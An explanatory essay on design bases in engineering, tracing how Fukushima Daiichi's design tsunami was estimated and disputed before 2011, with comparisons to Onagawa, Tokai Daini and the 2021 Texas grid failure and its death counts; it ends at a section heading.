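# Beyond-design-basis external events: Fukushima Daiichi, the 2021 Texas freeze, and the limits of AI safety claims

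## What a design basis is, and the two disasters in outline

A design basis is the set of conditions that engineers build an installation to withstand, such as a given strength of earthquake, depth of flood or degree of cold. Nobody can build for everything, so somebody has to set the limits. The term comes from nuclear engineering, and the best-known case of a plant that met something worse than its design basis is Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where a tsunami in March 2011 led to three core meltdowns. Texas had a related kind of disaster in February 2021, when the state's power grid lost so much generation during a cold snap that millions of people went without electricity. A claim that an AI system is safe has similar limits, since it rests on tests run under particular conditions.

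The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes international standards for nuclear safety, defines an external event as one "unconnected with the operation of a facility" that could affect its safety. It gives earthquakes, tornadoes, tsunamis and aircraft crashes as typical examples. For a pumping station beside a river, a flood is an external event, but a motor burning out because somebody skipped its maintenance is not.

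Suppose engineers assume that a river will rise no more than 3 m above its usual level, and build a pumping station to keep working at that height. Three metres is then the station's design basis for floods. The IAEA defines a design basis as "the range of conditions and events taken explicitly into account" in the design, such that the facility can withstand them without exceeding authorized limits. Because the events must be considered explicitly, a hazard that nobody wrote down is outside the basis, however likely it is. US law is more concrete. eCFR's *§ 50.2 Definitions*, part of the government's online copy of federal regulations, defines design bases as the functions that each structure or component must perform and the values that bound its design. Those values may come from accepted engineering practice or from an analysis of a postulated accident. For the pumping station, the function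 is to keep pumping and the value is 3 m.

A beyond-design-basis event is then a flood of 3.5 m, or a lorry crashing through the wall if nobody had thought about lorries. The nuclear industry's equivalent was an aircraft crash. Liu (2025) recounts in *Strategies for Nuclear Structures Under DEC, BDBA and Unforeseen Events* that, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US regulator required designers of new plants to consider the crash of a large commercial airliner, and classed it as beyond the design basis. The phrase can therefore cover events that people have foreseen. In a draft safety guide, the IAEA also uses it for a level of hazard that analysts deliberately set above the design level, to measure a plant's margin and look for cliff edges (points past which a little more hazard does much more damage).

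Margin is the distance between the load the designers assumed and the load that actually causes failure. If the station's motors sit on a plinth and stay dry until the water reaches 3.6 m, the margin is 0.6 m. Unlike a design basis, which somebody has to choose and record, a margin can exist without being measured, so the owner may not know about it.

Defence in depth means that several layers of protection stand behind one another, so that a later one works when an earlier one fails. The pumping station might have a flood wall, a drain pump behind the wall, a spare generator on the roof and a siren for the houses downstream. In nuclear practice the IAEA describes five levels:

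1. prevent failures and abnormal operation;
2. detect and control abnormal operation;
3. control accidents within the design basis;
4. control severe conditions in the plant and limit what follows from them;
5. reduce the harm from a large release of radioactive material.

The last two levels exist in case the first three are not enough. The agency also treats independence between the levels as necessary. If the drain pump and the spare generator share one switchboard in the basement, the station has fewer independent levels than its drawings show.

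### How engineers choose the number

A deterministic basis is the worst credible case. Engineers take the largest flood on record, or the largest earthquake they think a known fault could produce, perhaps add a safety margin, and build for that. The method does not use probability. Under the IAEA definition, a deterministic analysis uses single values for the key parameters, treats each as certain, and arrives at a single result. The American Nuclear Society's *Comparison of the Earthquake and Tsunami to Design Basis in Japan* describes US practice in roughly this way, with plants designed against the most severe natural events that have happened, or that scientists estimate to have happened, in the last 10,000 years. The method is easy to explain and check, but it gives no weight to events that experts do not consider credible.

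With a probabilistic basis, engineers choose a probability first, then the matching hazard size. For floods, they estimate how often each height occurs, choose an acceptable exceedance probability (the chance, usually per year, that the hazard is greater than a stated size) and find the corresponding height. North American regulators similarly sort nuclear events by frequency. In the bands Liu reports, disturbances that an operator should expect happen more than once in 100 years per reactor, design-basis accidents happen between once in 100 and once in 100,000 years, and anything rarer is beyond the design basis. The standard for tornadoes is stricter, with a design-basis frequency that can be as low as once in 10 million years.

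"Once in 1,000 years" sounds like a promise that nobody alive will see the event, and it isn't one. Call the yearly exceedance probability p. The chance of getting through one year without an exceedance is 1 − p, and if the years are independent, the chance of getting through n of them is that number multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one exceedance is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

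A 1-in-1,000-year event has an annual probability of 0.001. Over 40 years, a plausible working life for a reactor, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.999^40, or about 3.9%. The chance is about 33% for a 1-in-100-year event and about 0.4% for a 1-in-10,000-year event.

The formula assumes that p is the same every year and that each year is independent of the last. This may be wrong for a fault that has been storing up strain for centuries, or for weather in a changing climate. The formula also treats p as known, but for rare hazards p is estimated from a short record, and a modest error in that estimate matters more than anything else in the calculation. If the 1-in-1,000-year flood is really a 1-in-300-year flood, the 40-year chance is 12.5% instead of 3.9%.

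The American Nuclear Society concluded from the 10,000-year practice that flooding so far above the design basis "should not happen in the United States". That is a fair reading of the odds for any single plant, if the estimates are good, but the odds also depend on the number of sites. If a hundred independent sites each had a true 1-in-10,000 chance per year, the chance of an exceedance at one or more of them within 40 years would be about 33%. Neighbouring sites are not independent, because one earthquake can affect several plants. An exceedance is also not necessarily an accident, since the formula counts every flood above the basis, whether by a centimetre or by nine metres.

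### Fukushima Daiichi, March 2011

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) operated six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, all dating from the 1970s. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck roughly 200 km offshore. Units 1 to 3 were running and shut down automatically, as designed; Units 4 to 6 were already off. The site lost its outside power supply, and the emergency diesel generators started. The tsunami arrived about an hour later. TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* put the flood at about 14 to 15 m above the site datum, the zero level for heights there, based on water marks on buildings and slopes. The design tsunami was 5.7 m. The survey did not correct for ground movement during the earthquake. The ground around Units 1 to 4 stands at 10 m, so the water was 4 to 5 m deep around most of the seaward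 side of the main buildings.

Units 1, 2 and 3 lost core cooling and their fuel melted. Hydrogen explosions followed, and the plant released large amounts of radioactive material. Liu says "hundreds of thousands" of people were forced to evacuate, which is a loose figure. The earthquake and tsunami killed many thousands along the coast, and those deaths would have happened without the power station. The accident itself harmed people mostly by forcing them to leave their homes, many of them for years.

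### Texas, February 2021

Winter Storm Uri hit Texas and neighbouring states in mid-February 2021. Across the region, generating units broke down, ran below their rated output or failed to start. A power grid has to match supply to demand at every moment, and when supply runs short the operator's last resort is load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, ordered a total of about 20,000 MW of load shedding. FERC, the federal energy regulator, investigated with the body that sets US grid reliability standards and found that this was the largest manually controlled load shedding in US history (FERC, 2021). More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days.

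The death toll is still disputed, but the official figure is 246. Insurance Journal (2022) gives the state's breakdown: 161 people died of injuries from exposure to extreme cold, 25 of existing illnesses that the storm made worse (for example, by interrupting dialysis or oxygen), 22 on dangerous roads, 19 of carbon monoxide poisoning, 10 in fires and nine after falls. Most of the hypothermia victims were 60 or older. The state's earlier totals were 151 in spring 2021 and 210 that July.

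The higher estimates come from a different method. BuzzFeed News (2021) fitted a model to weekly deaths in 2015–2019 and used it to predict how many Texans would ordinarily have died in each week of 2021. It then subtracted that prediction, along with deaths attributed to COVID-19 on death certificates, from the actual number of deaths. For the week ending 20 February, this left 702 deaths, with a range of 426 to 978. The statistician Ariel Karlinsky, who had advised on that analysis, later estimated 814 (Karlinsky, in *Texas Winter Storm & Power-Crisis*), although he told state lawmakers that his number was "very, very preliminary" (KUT, 2022).

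The gap exists mostly because the two methods count different deaths. Texas DSHS (2021), the state health department, attributed a death to the storm only when a medical certifier had verified the link. In HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022), Karlinsky gave the example of a coroner who wrote "heart attack" for a patient whose life-support equipment had lost power, and who might never have linked the death to the storm. An excess-mortality estimate includes such a death whatever cause is on the certificate. However, the estimate is noisy and may include deaths unrelated to the storm, such as COVID-19 deaths that may have been recorded under other causes in early 2021.

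Noise doesn't seem large enough to explain the gap, since even the bottom of the BuzzFeed range, 426, is well above the official count of 246. The analysts also ran a similar calculation for Hurricane Harvey, which killed about 100 people in Texas in 2017, and found no clear increase in deaths, so the toll from that week in February was a good deal larger than Harvey's. It seems likely that the true toll was several hundred higher than the official count, though the exact figure is unreliable.

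It is harder to settle whether the cold or the blackout killed these people. Karlinsky pointed out to HPPR that neighbouring states had bad weather, kept their power on and saw no comparable rise in deaths. That points to the blackout, but homes in Oklahoma are probably better prepared for a hard freeze than homes in Houston. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* avoids that problem by comparing the 231 Texas nursing homes that reported losing power or water with the rest of a sample of 1,174. It linked the loss to a mortality rate 0.13% higher (95% confidence interval 0.03% to 0.23%). The effect is small, but nursing homes have staff on hand, and people alone in unheated houses may well have fared worse.

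Both methods miss some deaths. Manjula Shah, 85, of Austin, died of hypothermia during the blackout and is one of the 246. Her husband Lalji died four months later, and their daughter told HPPR she thought this was indirectly because her mother was no longer there. He is not in the state's count, and an estimate for a single week in February could not include him either.

### A licence and a forecast

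The limits set in advance had a different status at Fukushima than in Texas. A nuclear plant's design basis is part of its licence. In the US, eCFR's *§ 54.3 Definitions* defines a plant's licensing basis to include the regulator's requirements, the owner's written commitments to meet them, any later changes to those commitments, and the plant's design basis. In Japan the corresponding document is the establishment permit. An owner whose plant cannot withstand its design basis is therefore breaching an obligation.

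ERCOT had planning scenarios instead. The operator adds up the power it expects to have, subtracts the demand it expects to meet, and then repeats the calculation with colder weather or more broken plants. Utility Dive reported that, for one winter after the disaster, ERCOT forecast a peak demand of 67,398 MW against about 87,300 MW of resources, and also published extreme cases in which the grid would fall short by 9,000 MW or more. Such a result is a warning, but the scenario does not by itself require anyone to build or insulate anything. The closest thing to a design basis was what FERC calls the "stated ambient design temperature" of each generating unit. No one had committed to keeping the grid as a whole running at any particular temperature.

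## How the design tsunami for Fukushima Daiichi was calculated

Fukushima Daiichi had two design tsunami heights, one in its licence and one that TEPCO worked to. The licence figure, 3.1 m, dated from 1966 and was still the legal design basis on the day of the accident. After the accident, TEPCO quoted 5.7 m, which came from a recalculation it made voluntarily in 2002, although it had raised that figure to 6.1 m in 2009. The 2011 tsunami was about 13 m high at the shore and reached about 15.5 m on part of the site. All these heights are measured from the site datum, the reference level of the port of Onahama, 50 km to the south, which is about 0.7 m below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay.

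### The 1966 figure and the height of the ground

In the 1960s, engineers estimated future tsunamis from past ones because nobody could yet simulate them. For Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO chose the tsunami of May 1960, which began with a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile, the largest ever recorded by instruments. The waves took 23 hours to reach Japan, where they killed 138 people (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, 2015). The tide record at Onahama showed a level of 3.122 m, which TEPCO adopted as the design tsunami height (IAEA, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, 2015).

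The 3.122 m included the tide. When TEPCO later applied to build more units at Fukushima Daini, a sister plant 12 km to the south, it estimated the tsunami's own contribution at 2.2 m and added it to the mean high tide, which gave about 3.7 m. If TEPCO had assumed that the same Chilean wave arrived at high tide at Fukushima Daiichi, its figure for that plant would have been more than half a metre higher. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) notes that the millimetres in the 3.122 m figure have no significance.

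A single reading from one port is weak evidence. Under the common deterministic practice of the time, engineers allowed for such limited data by assuming an earthquake somewhat larger than the region's largest on record, at the closest point to the site. The IAEA found that TEPCO took neither precaution with the tsunami. In the agency's view, TEPCO could also have postulated a magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan by analogy with those in Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964 (magnitude 9.2), which occurred on the same belt of faults around the Pacific. That seems a lot to ask of an engineer in 1966, when, as the National Research Council points out, scientists were only just accepting plate tectonics, but it was much more reasonable in 2002.

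TEPCO built the plant below the site's natural ground level, which was 30 to 35 m above the datum. It cut the ground down to 10 m for the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 and 13 m for Units 5 and 6, and put the seawater pumps on a strip at 4 m.

The company later reconstructed its reasons for choosing a low site, partly by interviewing former employees. A reactor needs a constant flow of seawater for cooling, and the electricity to lift that water 30 m for decades would have been expensive. A low site also made it easier to unload heavy equipment from ships. The builders would have had to dig deep in any case, because the firm ground they needed for the reactors lay below layers of clay and sandstone. The cost of digging, however, favored a higher site. The IAEA concluded that the cost of cooling water was the main reason, and that the choice rested on an assumption that floods would not reach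 the plant.

The choice doesn't look reckless for a 3.1 m tsunami. It put the main buildings nearly 7 m above the water, although the pumps were less than 1 m above it. Engineers call a site "dry" if everything that matters for safety stands above the design flood, so a higher flood estimate can make a dry site wet even if the ground stays the same. The 2011 earthquake also lowered the site by about 0.66 m, so the main level was at about 9.3 m when the water arrived.

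### The JSCE method

The IAEA lists no new tsunami evaluation by TEPCO between 1966 and 2002, although simulation became practical in the mid-1970s. The push for a better method came from a 1993 tsunami in the Sea of Japan, which sent an 11 m flood over parts of a 4.5 m seawall on the island of Okushiri. Seven ministries and agencies then wrote a guide to tsunami countermeasures, in which they told planners to consider the largest tsunami that a hypothetical earthquake could cause as well as the largest on record. Nuclear plants had no standard method of their own, so the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE), an academic society, set up a subcommittee in 1999 to write one, according to its *Present State of Approaches for Ensuring Safety against Tsunami*.

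Off north-eastern Japan, the Pacific plate pushes down beneath the plate that carries the country. The two plates meet at the Japan Trench, roughly 200 km offshore. They stick together for long periods and then slip, which raises or lowers the sea floor and moves the water above it. If an engineer can specify where the plates slip, over how large an area, at what angle and how far, a computer can calculate the wave that reaches a given harbour.

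JSCE's *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002) turns this into a procedure, which comes down to five steps:

1. Search the historical literature for the tsunamis that affected the site most. Build a fault model for each, simulate it, and adjust the model until the computed heights match the recorded ones.
2. Divide the surrounding sea into source areas and give each a standard fault model, including a maximum magnitude.
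3. Vary the uncertain parameters of each model within a reasonable range, such as the fault's position, depth, direction and tilt, and simulate every variant.
4. Pick the variant that produces the highest water at the site, and add the mean high tide. Do the same for the lowest water, because the pumps fail if the sea drops below their intakes.
5. Check that the result exceeds every recorded or calculated historical tsunami at the site, and that the simulations together exceed every recorded height nearby.

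A November 2010 TEPCO presentation, described by Synolakis and Kânoğlu, shows a 4.4 m wave and a 1.3 m tide adding up to 5.7 m.

The subcommittee pointed out that even a model that reproduces past tsunami heights correctly on average has a 50% chance of underestimating the true height, and it aimed to allow for this by varying the parameters. The resulting design tsunamis were on average twice as high as the historical ones. The subcommittee left out tsunamis caused by volcanoes and meteorites, which it considered too infrequent, and treated landslides as already included in the earthquake models. It covered only water level, not the force of the water or the debris it carries.

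The weak point was step 2. Varying a fault's parameters covers uncertainty about earthquakes on the list, but not about earthquakes missing from it. For plate-boundary earthquakes, the list came from the historical record. Step 5 could not catch an omission either, because engineers could compare their results only with recorded tsunamis. The subcommittee also allowed them to disregard historical tsunamis that had left no recorded heights near the site. On a coast with few recorded tsunamis, a low design tsunami passes the check easily.

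### The missing source

In 2002, TEPCO ran 145 tsunami simulations with sources in eight zones. The highest water level, 5.7 m, came from simulating a 1938 earthquake off Fukushima with its magnitude raised from 7.9 to 8. A timeline that Nuclear Engineering International took from TEPCO gives a range of 5.4 to 5.7 m, presumably because the height differed between units.

TEPCO's calculations included an earthquake off Fukushima, but not one at the Japan Trench there, because no large earthquake had been recorded on that part of the trench. Slip near the trench can raise a far bigger wave than the shaking suggests, in what seismologists call a tsunami earthquake. One struck off Iwate, more than 100 km north of Fukushima, in 1896. Its tsunami reached 38 m and killed 22,000 people. Synolakis and Kânoğlu list its magnitude as about 7.6, though later estimates put it at 8.3. Under the JSCE method,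 engineers simulated an earthquake of this kind where it had happened. When TEPCO instead placed the 1896 source off Fukushima in a trial calculation in 2008, the water reached 15.7 m on part of the site.

Synolakis and Kânoğlu think that no experienced tsunami engineer should have accepted the 2002 source list. They argue that best practice for a nuclear plant is to assume that the largest earthquake inferred for a region could happen anywhere along the coast of interest. They find it "inconceivable" that plants so close together had different design earthquakes. They also object that TEPCO's finest simulation grid had 20 m cells, which were too coarse to resolve the breakwater in front of the plant, even though researchers were already modelling a Greek harbour of about the same size at 2 m. They may be wrong about one detail. They give TEPCO's design earthquake a magnitude of about 7.5,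 but the IAEA's fuller account of the 145 runs gives 8.

The IAEA concluded that the JSCE procedure itself gives conservative heights when the engineer uses the right source, and the 2008 result supports this. But that result agreed with the 2011 tsunami partly by luck. The real earthquake was much larger than any that TEPCO had modeled, and broke about 500 km of the fault. It produced several trains of waves, some of which reached Fukushima Daiichi almost in step and reinforced one another. This did not happen at Fukushima Daini, where the tsunami was about 9 m high. Nobody had foreseen this effect, and the JSCE method did not explicitly consider it.

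TEPCO revisited the figure twice more under accepted assumptions:

| Year | Highest water level | Basis | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Tide record of the 1960 Chilean tsunami | Used it for the licence |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | JSCE method, 145 simulations | Raised the seawater pumps |
| 2007 | 4.7 m and about 5 m | Disaster-prevention scenarios of two prefectures | Nothing, as both were below 5.7 m |
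| 2009 | 6.1 m | JSCE method with newer sea-floor and tide data | Raised the seawater pumps again |

The 2007 scenarios had more effect further south. At the Tokai Daini plant, Ibaraki Prefecture's scenario gave a tsunami height of about 5.7 m, higher than the owner's figure of 4.9 m, so the owner built a wall to protect its seawater pumps. Synolakis and Kânoğlu report that it finished the wall on 9 March 2011, two days before the tsunami, which reached 5.4 m there. The plant lost one of its three emergency generators but shut down safely.

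Accounts of what TEPCO did after the 2009 revision differ. Synolakis and Kânoğlu write that nobody followed it up, and the November 2010 presentation still gave 5.7 m as the highest expected water level. The IAEA and the National Research Council both report that TEPCO raised the pumps in response. Both relied on TEPCO for this information, and the IAEA could not establish whether TEPCO had raised whole pumps or only their motors.

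The regulator had not requested the recalculations, and TEPCO did not formally submit them. The design tsunami height in the licence therefore stayed at 3.1 m, and even a 3.5 m flood would have been beyond the plant's legal design basis. The recalculations led to changes to the pumps but not to the main buildings, because 6.1 m was still well below the 10 m ground they stood on.

### Onagawa

The Onagawa plant, which Tohoku Electric Power Company runs about 120 km north of Fukushima Daiichi, started with almost the same official design tsunami. Its 1970 permit gave a height of 2 to 3 m, based on a literature survey. Two years earlier, an in-house committee of civil engineers had interviewed local people and concluded from the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 that the likely maximum was about 3 m. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, the committee also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611. It did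 not know how high either had reached at the site, but it set the ground level at 14.8 m.

So the height of the Onagawa site was not based on a calculation. Later calculations gave tsunami heights closer to it. A simulation of the 1611 tsunami gave 9.1 m in 1987, and the JSCE method gave 13.6 m in 2002, which would have been alarming for a plant standing at 10 m.

Onagawa was the nuclear plant closest to the 2011 earthquake. The National Research Council puts the tsunami there at 13 m and the IAEA at 13.8 m, while the ground sank by about 1 m. That left a margin of 0.8 m at best, and hardly any by the IAEA's figure. The main part of the site stayed dry, but seawater entered the basement of one reactor building through a pump conduit. It flooded the cooling pumps of two emergency generators, which then stopped. Three other generators kept running, and one of the five outside power lines had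 survived the earthquake. By early the next morning all three reactors were in cold shutdown, with their cooling water below 100°C.

Synolakis and Kânoğlu credit a better safety culture at Tohoku Electric. That is probably part of the reason, since the company paid for a height that its permit did not require. But the committee also had more evidence of large tsunamis. People around Onagawa could tell the engineers about tsunamis that had destroyed villages, and the narrow inlets of that coast make waves higher. Fukushima has a straight coast, and the recorded tsunamis there were only a few metres high. The same committee might well have chosen a lower height there.

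The comparison also tests the JSCE method, because waves of similar height hit both plants. The method came within about half a metre of the wave height at Onagawa, where the list of earthquakes included the large ones to the north. At Fukushima Daiichi, its estimate was less than half the actual height. Errors in the wave simulation are unlikely to explain such a large gap at only one site.

### What a short record can hide

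The recorded tsunami heights that TEPCO could use for this coast went back to about 1611, so by 2002 the record was some 400 years long. In 2001 geologists had suggested that very large tsunamis might hit Japan's east coast every 800 to 1,100 years. Suppose that a certain stretch of coast has one every 1,000 years on average, and that each year is independent of the last. The chance that a 400-year record contains none is

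0.999^400 ≈ 0.67

or two in three. At an interval of 800 years the chance is 61%, and at 1,100 years it is 70%. An engineer who finds no large tsunami in such a record has found what he should expect to find whether or not the hazard exists.

The calculation can also be run backwards to find how frequent tsunamis would have to be for an empty 400-year record to be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the yearly probability p has to satisfy (1 − p)^400 < 0.05, so p must be greater than about 0.0075, or one tsunami every 134 years. An empty record is therefore decent evidence against a tsunami that comes every century, but very weak evidence against one that comes every thousand years. The record would have to be about 3,000 years long to have a 95% chance of including at least one thousand-year tsunami.

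Nuclear engineers want to cover even rarer hazards, with a probability of about 1 in 10,000 per year. A 400-year record has only a 4% chance of containing one. Doubling the largest recorded height, as the JSCE method did on average, helps if the record contains a moderately large tsunami, but otherwise the result is still small. Twice the Chilean tsunami's recorded height at Onahama is 6.2 m, close to the figure that TEPCO reached in 2009 through a much longer calculation.

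The assumption of independent years is generous here, because strain may build up on the fault during a quiet period. The lack of recorded large earthquakes at the trench off Fukushima could mean that the fault there does not produce them, or that it produces them too rarely for anyone to have recorded one. By leaving the source out, TEPCO in effect adopted the first explanation, though it could not tell from the record which was right.

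### TEPCO's probabilistic study

TEPCO tried probabilistic analysis, a method that can include earthquakes that might or might not be possible. Engineers already used it routinely for earthquake shaking, but Annaka, Satake and colleagues, in *Probabilistic tsunami hazard analysis based on logic-tree approach*, called it rare for tsunamis in 2006. In July of that year, analysts from TEPCO and an affiliated company presented *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* at a nuclear engineering conference in Miami. They acknowledged that a tsunami could exceed whatever design height was set, because so much about tsunamis is uncertain.

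They used a logic tree. Where experts disagree (say, on whether a large earthquake can happen at a given place), the analyst draws a branch for each answer and gives each branch a weight. Every path through the tree yields a hazard curve, which plots tsunami height against the yearly chance of exceeding it. The analyst then reports the weighted mean and the spread of these curves. The results depend heavily on the weights. In a related study of Japanese coasts, *Logic-tree Approach for Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis*, Annaka, Satake and Sakakiyama took the weights for competing hypotheses from a questionnaire they sent to earthquake and tsunami experts.

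The IAEA reports that the trial put the yearly probability of a tsunami exceeding 10 m, the ground level of the main buildings at Fukushima Daiichi, at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. That is at most a 0.04% chance over 40 years. Taken at face value, the result was reassuring, since even the highest estimate was a tenth of the yearly probability that a 1-in-10,000-year standard would allow.

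A made-up example shows how a logic tree can produce such a number. Suppose one branch has a source that sends a tsunami over the 10 m ground every 1,000 years on average, the other has no such source, and nothing else can flood the site. If the experts give the first branch a weight of 1%, the mean frequency of flooding is 1 in 100,000 per year. With a weight of 30%, it is about 1 in 3,300. The mean therefore reflects disagreement among the experts, but the method cannot correct a mistaken belief that most of them share. The trial may have come out low for a similar reason, as many experts at the time doubted that the trench off Fukushima could produce a great earthquake.

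A flood above 10 m within 40 years is about a hundred times more likely if the true yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 than if it is 1 in 100,000. One tsunami does not prove that the estimate was too low, since rare events do happen, but that seems a much more plausible explanation than bad luck.

TEPCO did not use the result. It had run the trial to test and improve a prototype method that JSCE was still developing, and it did not regard the output as the actual frequency of tsunamis at the plant. That caution was reasonable for a new method. The analysts also could not yet estimate the damage each tsunami height would do, because methods for that were still in development. The study produced no design value. When TEPCO next raised its design tsunami, in 2009, it went back to the 2002 method and list of sources, and the figure rose by 0.4 m.

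## The dispute over a higher tsunami before and after 2011

In July 2002, five months after the JSCE published its method, a committee of the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion (HERP) published a long-term evaluation of the Japan Trench. The Japanese government had set up HERP to evaluate earthquake risks centrally. The committee concluded that a tsunami earthquake like the one of 1896 could strike anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. This contradicted the source list that TEPCO was using with the JSCE method. By 2008 TEPCO had calculated what such an earthquake would mean for the plant. It asked for more research, which was still unfinished when the tsunami struck in 2011.

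### The evidence, 2002 to 2011

According to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022), the committee put the chance of such an earthquake somewhere along the trench at about 20% within 30 years and 30% within 50 years. It expected a tsunami magnitude, which rates an earthquake by the tsunami it produces, of about 8.2. Yuichi Kaido's *The TEPCO Shareholders' Lawsuit* gives the chance for the stretch off Fukushima alone as 6% within 30 years. Kaido represented shareholders who sued TEPCO's former executives, so his account of the dispute is partisan.

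These percentages need very little seismology. The committee counted three tsunami earthquakes along the trench in 400 years, or one every 133 years. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 years is

1 − (1 − 1/133)^30 ≈ 0.20

and the same formula gives 31% for 50 years. A 6% chance within 30 years works out at about one earthquake every 500 years off Fukushima. That is roughly the figure to expect if each earthquake breaks a quarter of the trench and any quarter is equally likely.

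The JSCE method kept each tsunami earthquake at the place where it had happened, while HERP's committee pooled the record of the whole trench, treating four stretches with 400 years of history each as one stretch with 1,600 years. Pooling is a sensible way to make up for a short record if the stretches are alike. TEPCO's 2006 trial study put the yearly chance of a tsunami above the plant's 10 m ground at 1 in 100,000 at most, about 200 times lower than HERP's 1 in 500. The two numbers measure slightly different things, since some earthquakes off Fukushima would not flood the 10 m ground, but that is unlikely to account for a factor of 200.

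The evaluation changed nothing at the plant for several years. The JSCE considered it between 2003 and 2005 as part of its research on probabilistic methods, according to TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*. In September 2006, the government's Nuclear Safety Commission revised its guide to earthquake-resistant design. Plants now had to keep their safety functions in any tsunami that could appropriately be assumed to occur during their lifetime, even an extremely rare one. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told operators to check their existing plants against the new guide. TEPCO submitted an interim report in March 2008 and left tsunamis for the final report.

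For that check, TEPCO asked an affiliated company to calculate a tsunami from the HERP evaluation. The trial calculation moved the 1896 earthquake to the trench off Fukushima, and the analysts reported it around April 2008. The National Research Council gives a wave height of 8.4 to 10.2 m and a maximum water height on land of 13.7 to 15.7 m. The highest value was for the south-east side of the site. On the east side, facing the sea, the water stayed below 10 m. At Unit 4, the water would have stood about 2.6 m deep beside the reactor building and 2.0 m deep beside the turbine building.

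Evidence was also accumulating from the Jogan tsunami of 869, which left layers of sand on the coastal plains of north-eastern Japan. Researchers studied these layers more closely after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. In 2008 Kenji Satake, a tsunami researcher who had also worked on the logic-tree studies, sent TEPCO a draft paper with possible fault models for the Jogan earthquake. TEPCO used them to calculate a tsunami height of 8.7 to 9.2 m at Fukushima Daiichi, below the main buildings but well above the seawater pumps that cooled emergency generators. If TEPCO had then varied the fault model, as it did for its design tsunami, an increase of less than a tenth in the higher figure would have brought the water to 10 m.

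Satake published the paper in April 2009. By TEPCO's summary, he concluded that more surveys were needed to determine the fault model. TEPCO dug for Jogan deposits itself the following winter and found them at sites north of the plant, at elevations of 0.5 to 4 m, but not further south. TEPCO treated the source as still undetermined. The survey did not rule out a higher tsunami. Sand at 4 m shows that the water rose to at least 4 m, and sites without sand may have stayed dry or may have lost their sand over 1,100 years.

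In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government research institute, raised Jogan before a panel that advised on nuclear regulation. "I would like to ask why you have not touched on this at all," he said, and called the omission unacceptable. Kageyama (2012) reported the exchange for the Associated Press in *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late*. His objection had little immediate effect. In July NISA accepted the interim report and asked TEPCO to respond appropriately to the results of research on Jogan.

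According to its own chronology, TEPCO explained the Jogan tsunami to NISA in August and September 2009. It briefed the agency again on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami, with a three-page paper marked "handle with care". The paper had one diagram of the estimate from the JSCE method and two of higher academic projections. Kageyama reports that these higher projections reached 10 m, which matches the wave heights TEPCO had calculated in 2008, not the 15.7 m flood. TEPCO promised to review tsunami precautions at all its plants by mid-April and to reassess Fukushima by October. Masaru Kobayashi, who headed NISA's earthquake-safety section, described the meeting as polite and perfunctory, lasting 30 or 40 minutes. He said he had never seen the estimates before and had told TEPCO to respond quickly. TEPCO's spokeswoman replied that the government had ordered no immediate action.

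### What TEPCO decided in 2008

TEPCO's civil engineers proposed tsunami countermeasures to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, in June and July 2008. Muto rejected the proposals and had the company ask the JSCE to study the method of evaluating tsunamis first. TEPCO staff told the National Research Council that the study was to run from 2009 to 2012 and lead to a new method in 2013. TEPCO would then have needed time to recalculate its wave heights, and several years to build a sea wall if the new heights required one, so the plant could hardly have had a wall before the second half of the 2010s.

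TEPCO gave the council three reasons for waiting: nobody had recorded an earthquake of about magnitude 8 off Fukushima, neither the JSCE nor government agencies thought a large tsunami source existed there, and the Jogan source was still undetermined. The second reason is odd because HERP, a government body, had concluded the opposite.

Other motives may have influenced Muto's decision. The Tokyo District Court's 2022 judgment cited remarks that Toshiaki Sakai, of the civil engineering group, made to other plant operators. He explained the decision partly by asking how TEPCO would manage if both Fukushima plants shut down while its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, idle since an earthquake in 2007, was still closed. The judges could not dispel the suspicion that Muto had been trying to delay, but they also found his decision somewhat rational.

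TEPCO acted quickly on other hazards. After the 2007 earthquake, it gave Fukushima Daiichi an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and a fire-fighting system that could also inject water into the reactors, and both helped in 2011. The National Research Council called it "puzzling" that the 2008 tsunami results produced no similar urgency. One plausible explanation is that TEPCO had just suffered earthquake damage, whereas the tsunami was only a calculated result that its managers hoped was wrong.

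After a new tsunami estimate, the owner of the Tokai Daini plant had built a wall to 6.1 m, 0.7 m higher than the tsunami reached there. The earthquake cut off all outside power until 13 March, so cooling the reactor depended on the emergency generators and the seawater pumps that served them. The owner had also waterproofed buildings or rooms with important equipment, which the Tokyo District Court later cited as an example of what TEPCO could have done.

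However, the new estimate at Tokai Daini was less than 1 m above the old one, while the estimated flood level at Fukushima Daiichi rose by 10 m. The Tokai Daini estimate also came from a prefecture's disaster plan that applied to the owner's coast. Tokai Daini is therefore a good precedent for waterproofing at Fukushima Daiichi, but a weak one for a huge sea wall.

### "The evaluation was not established science"

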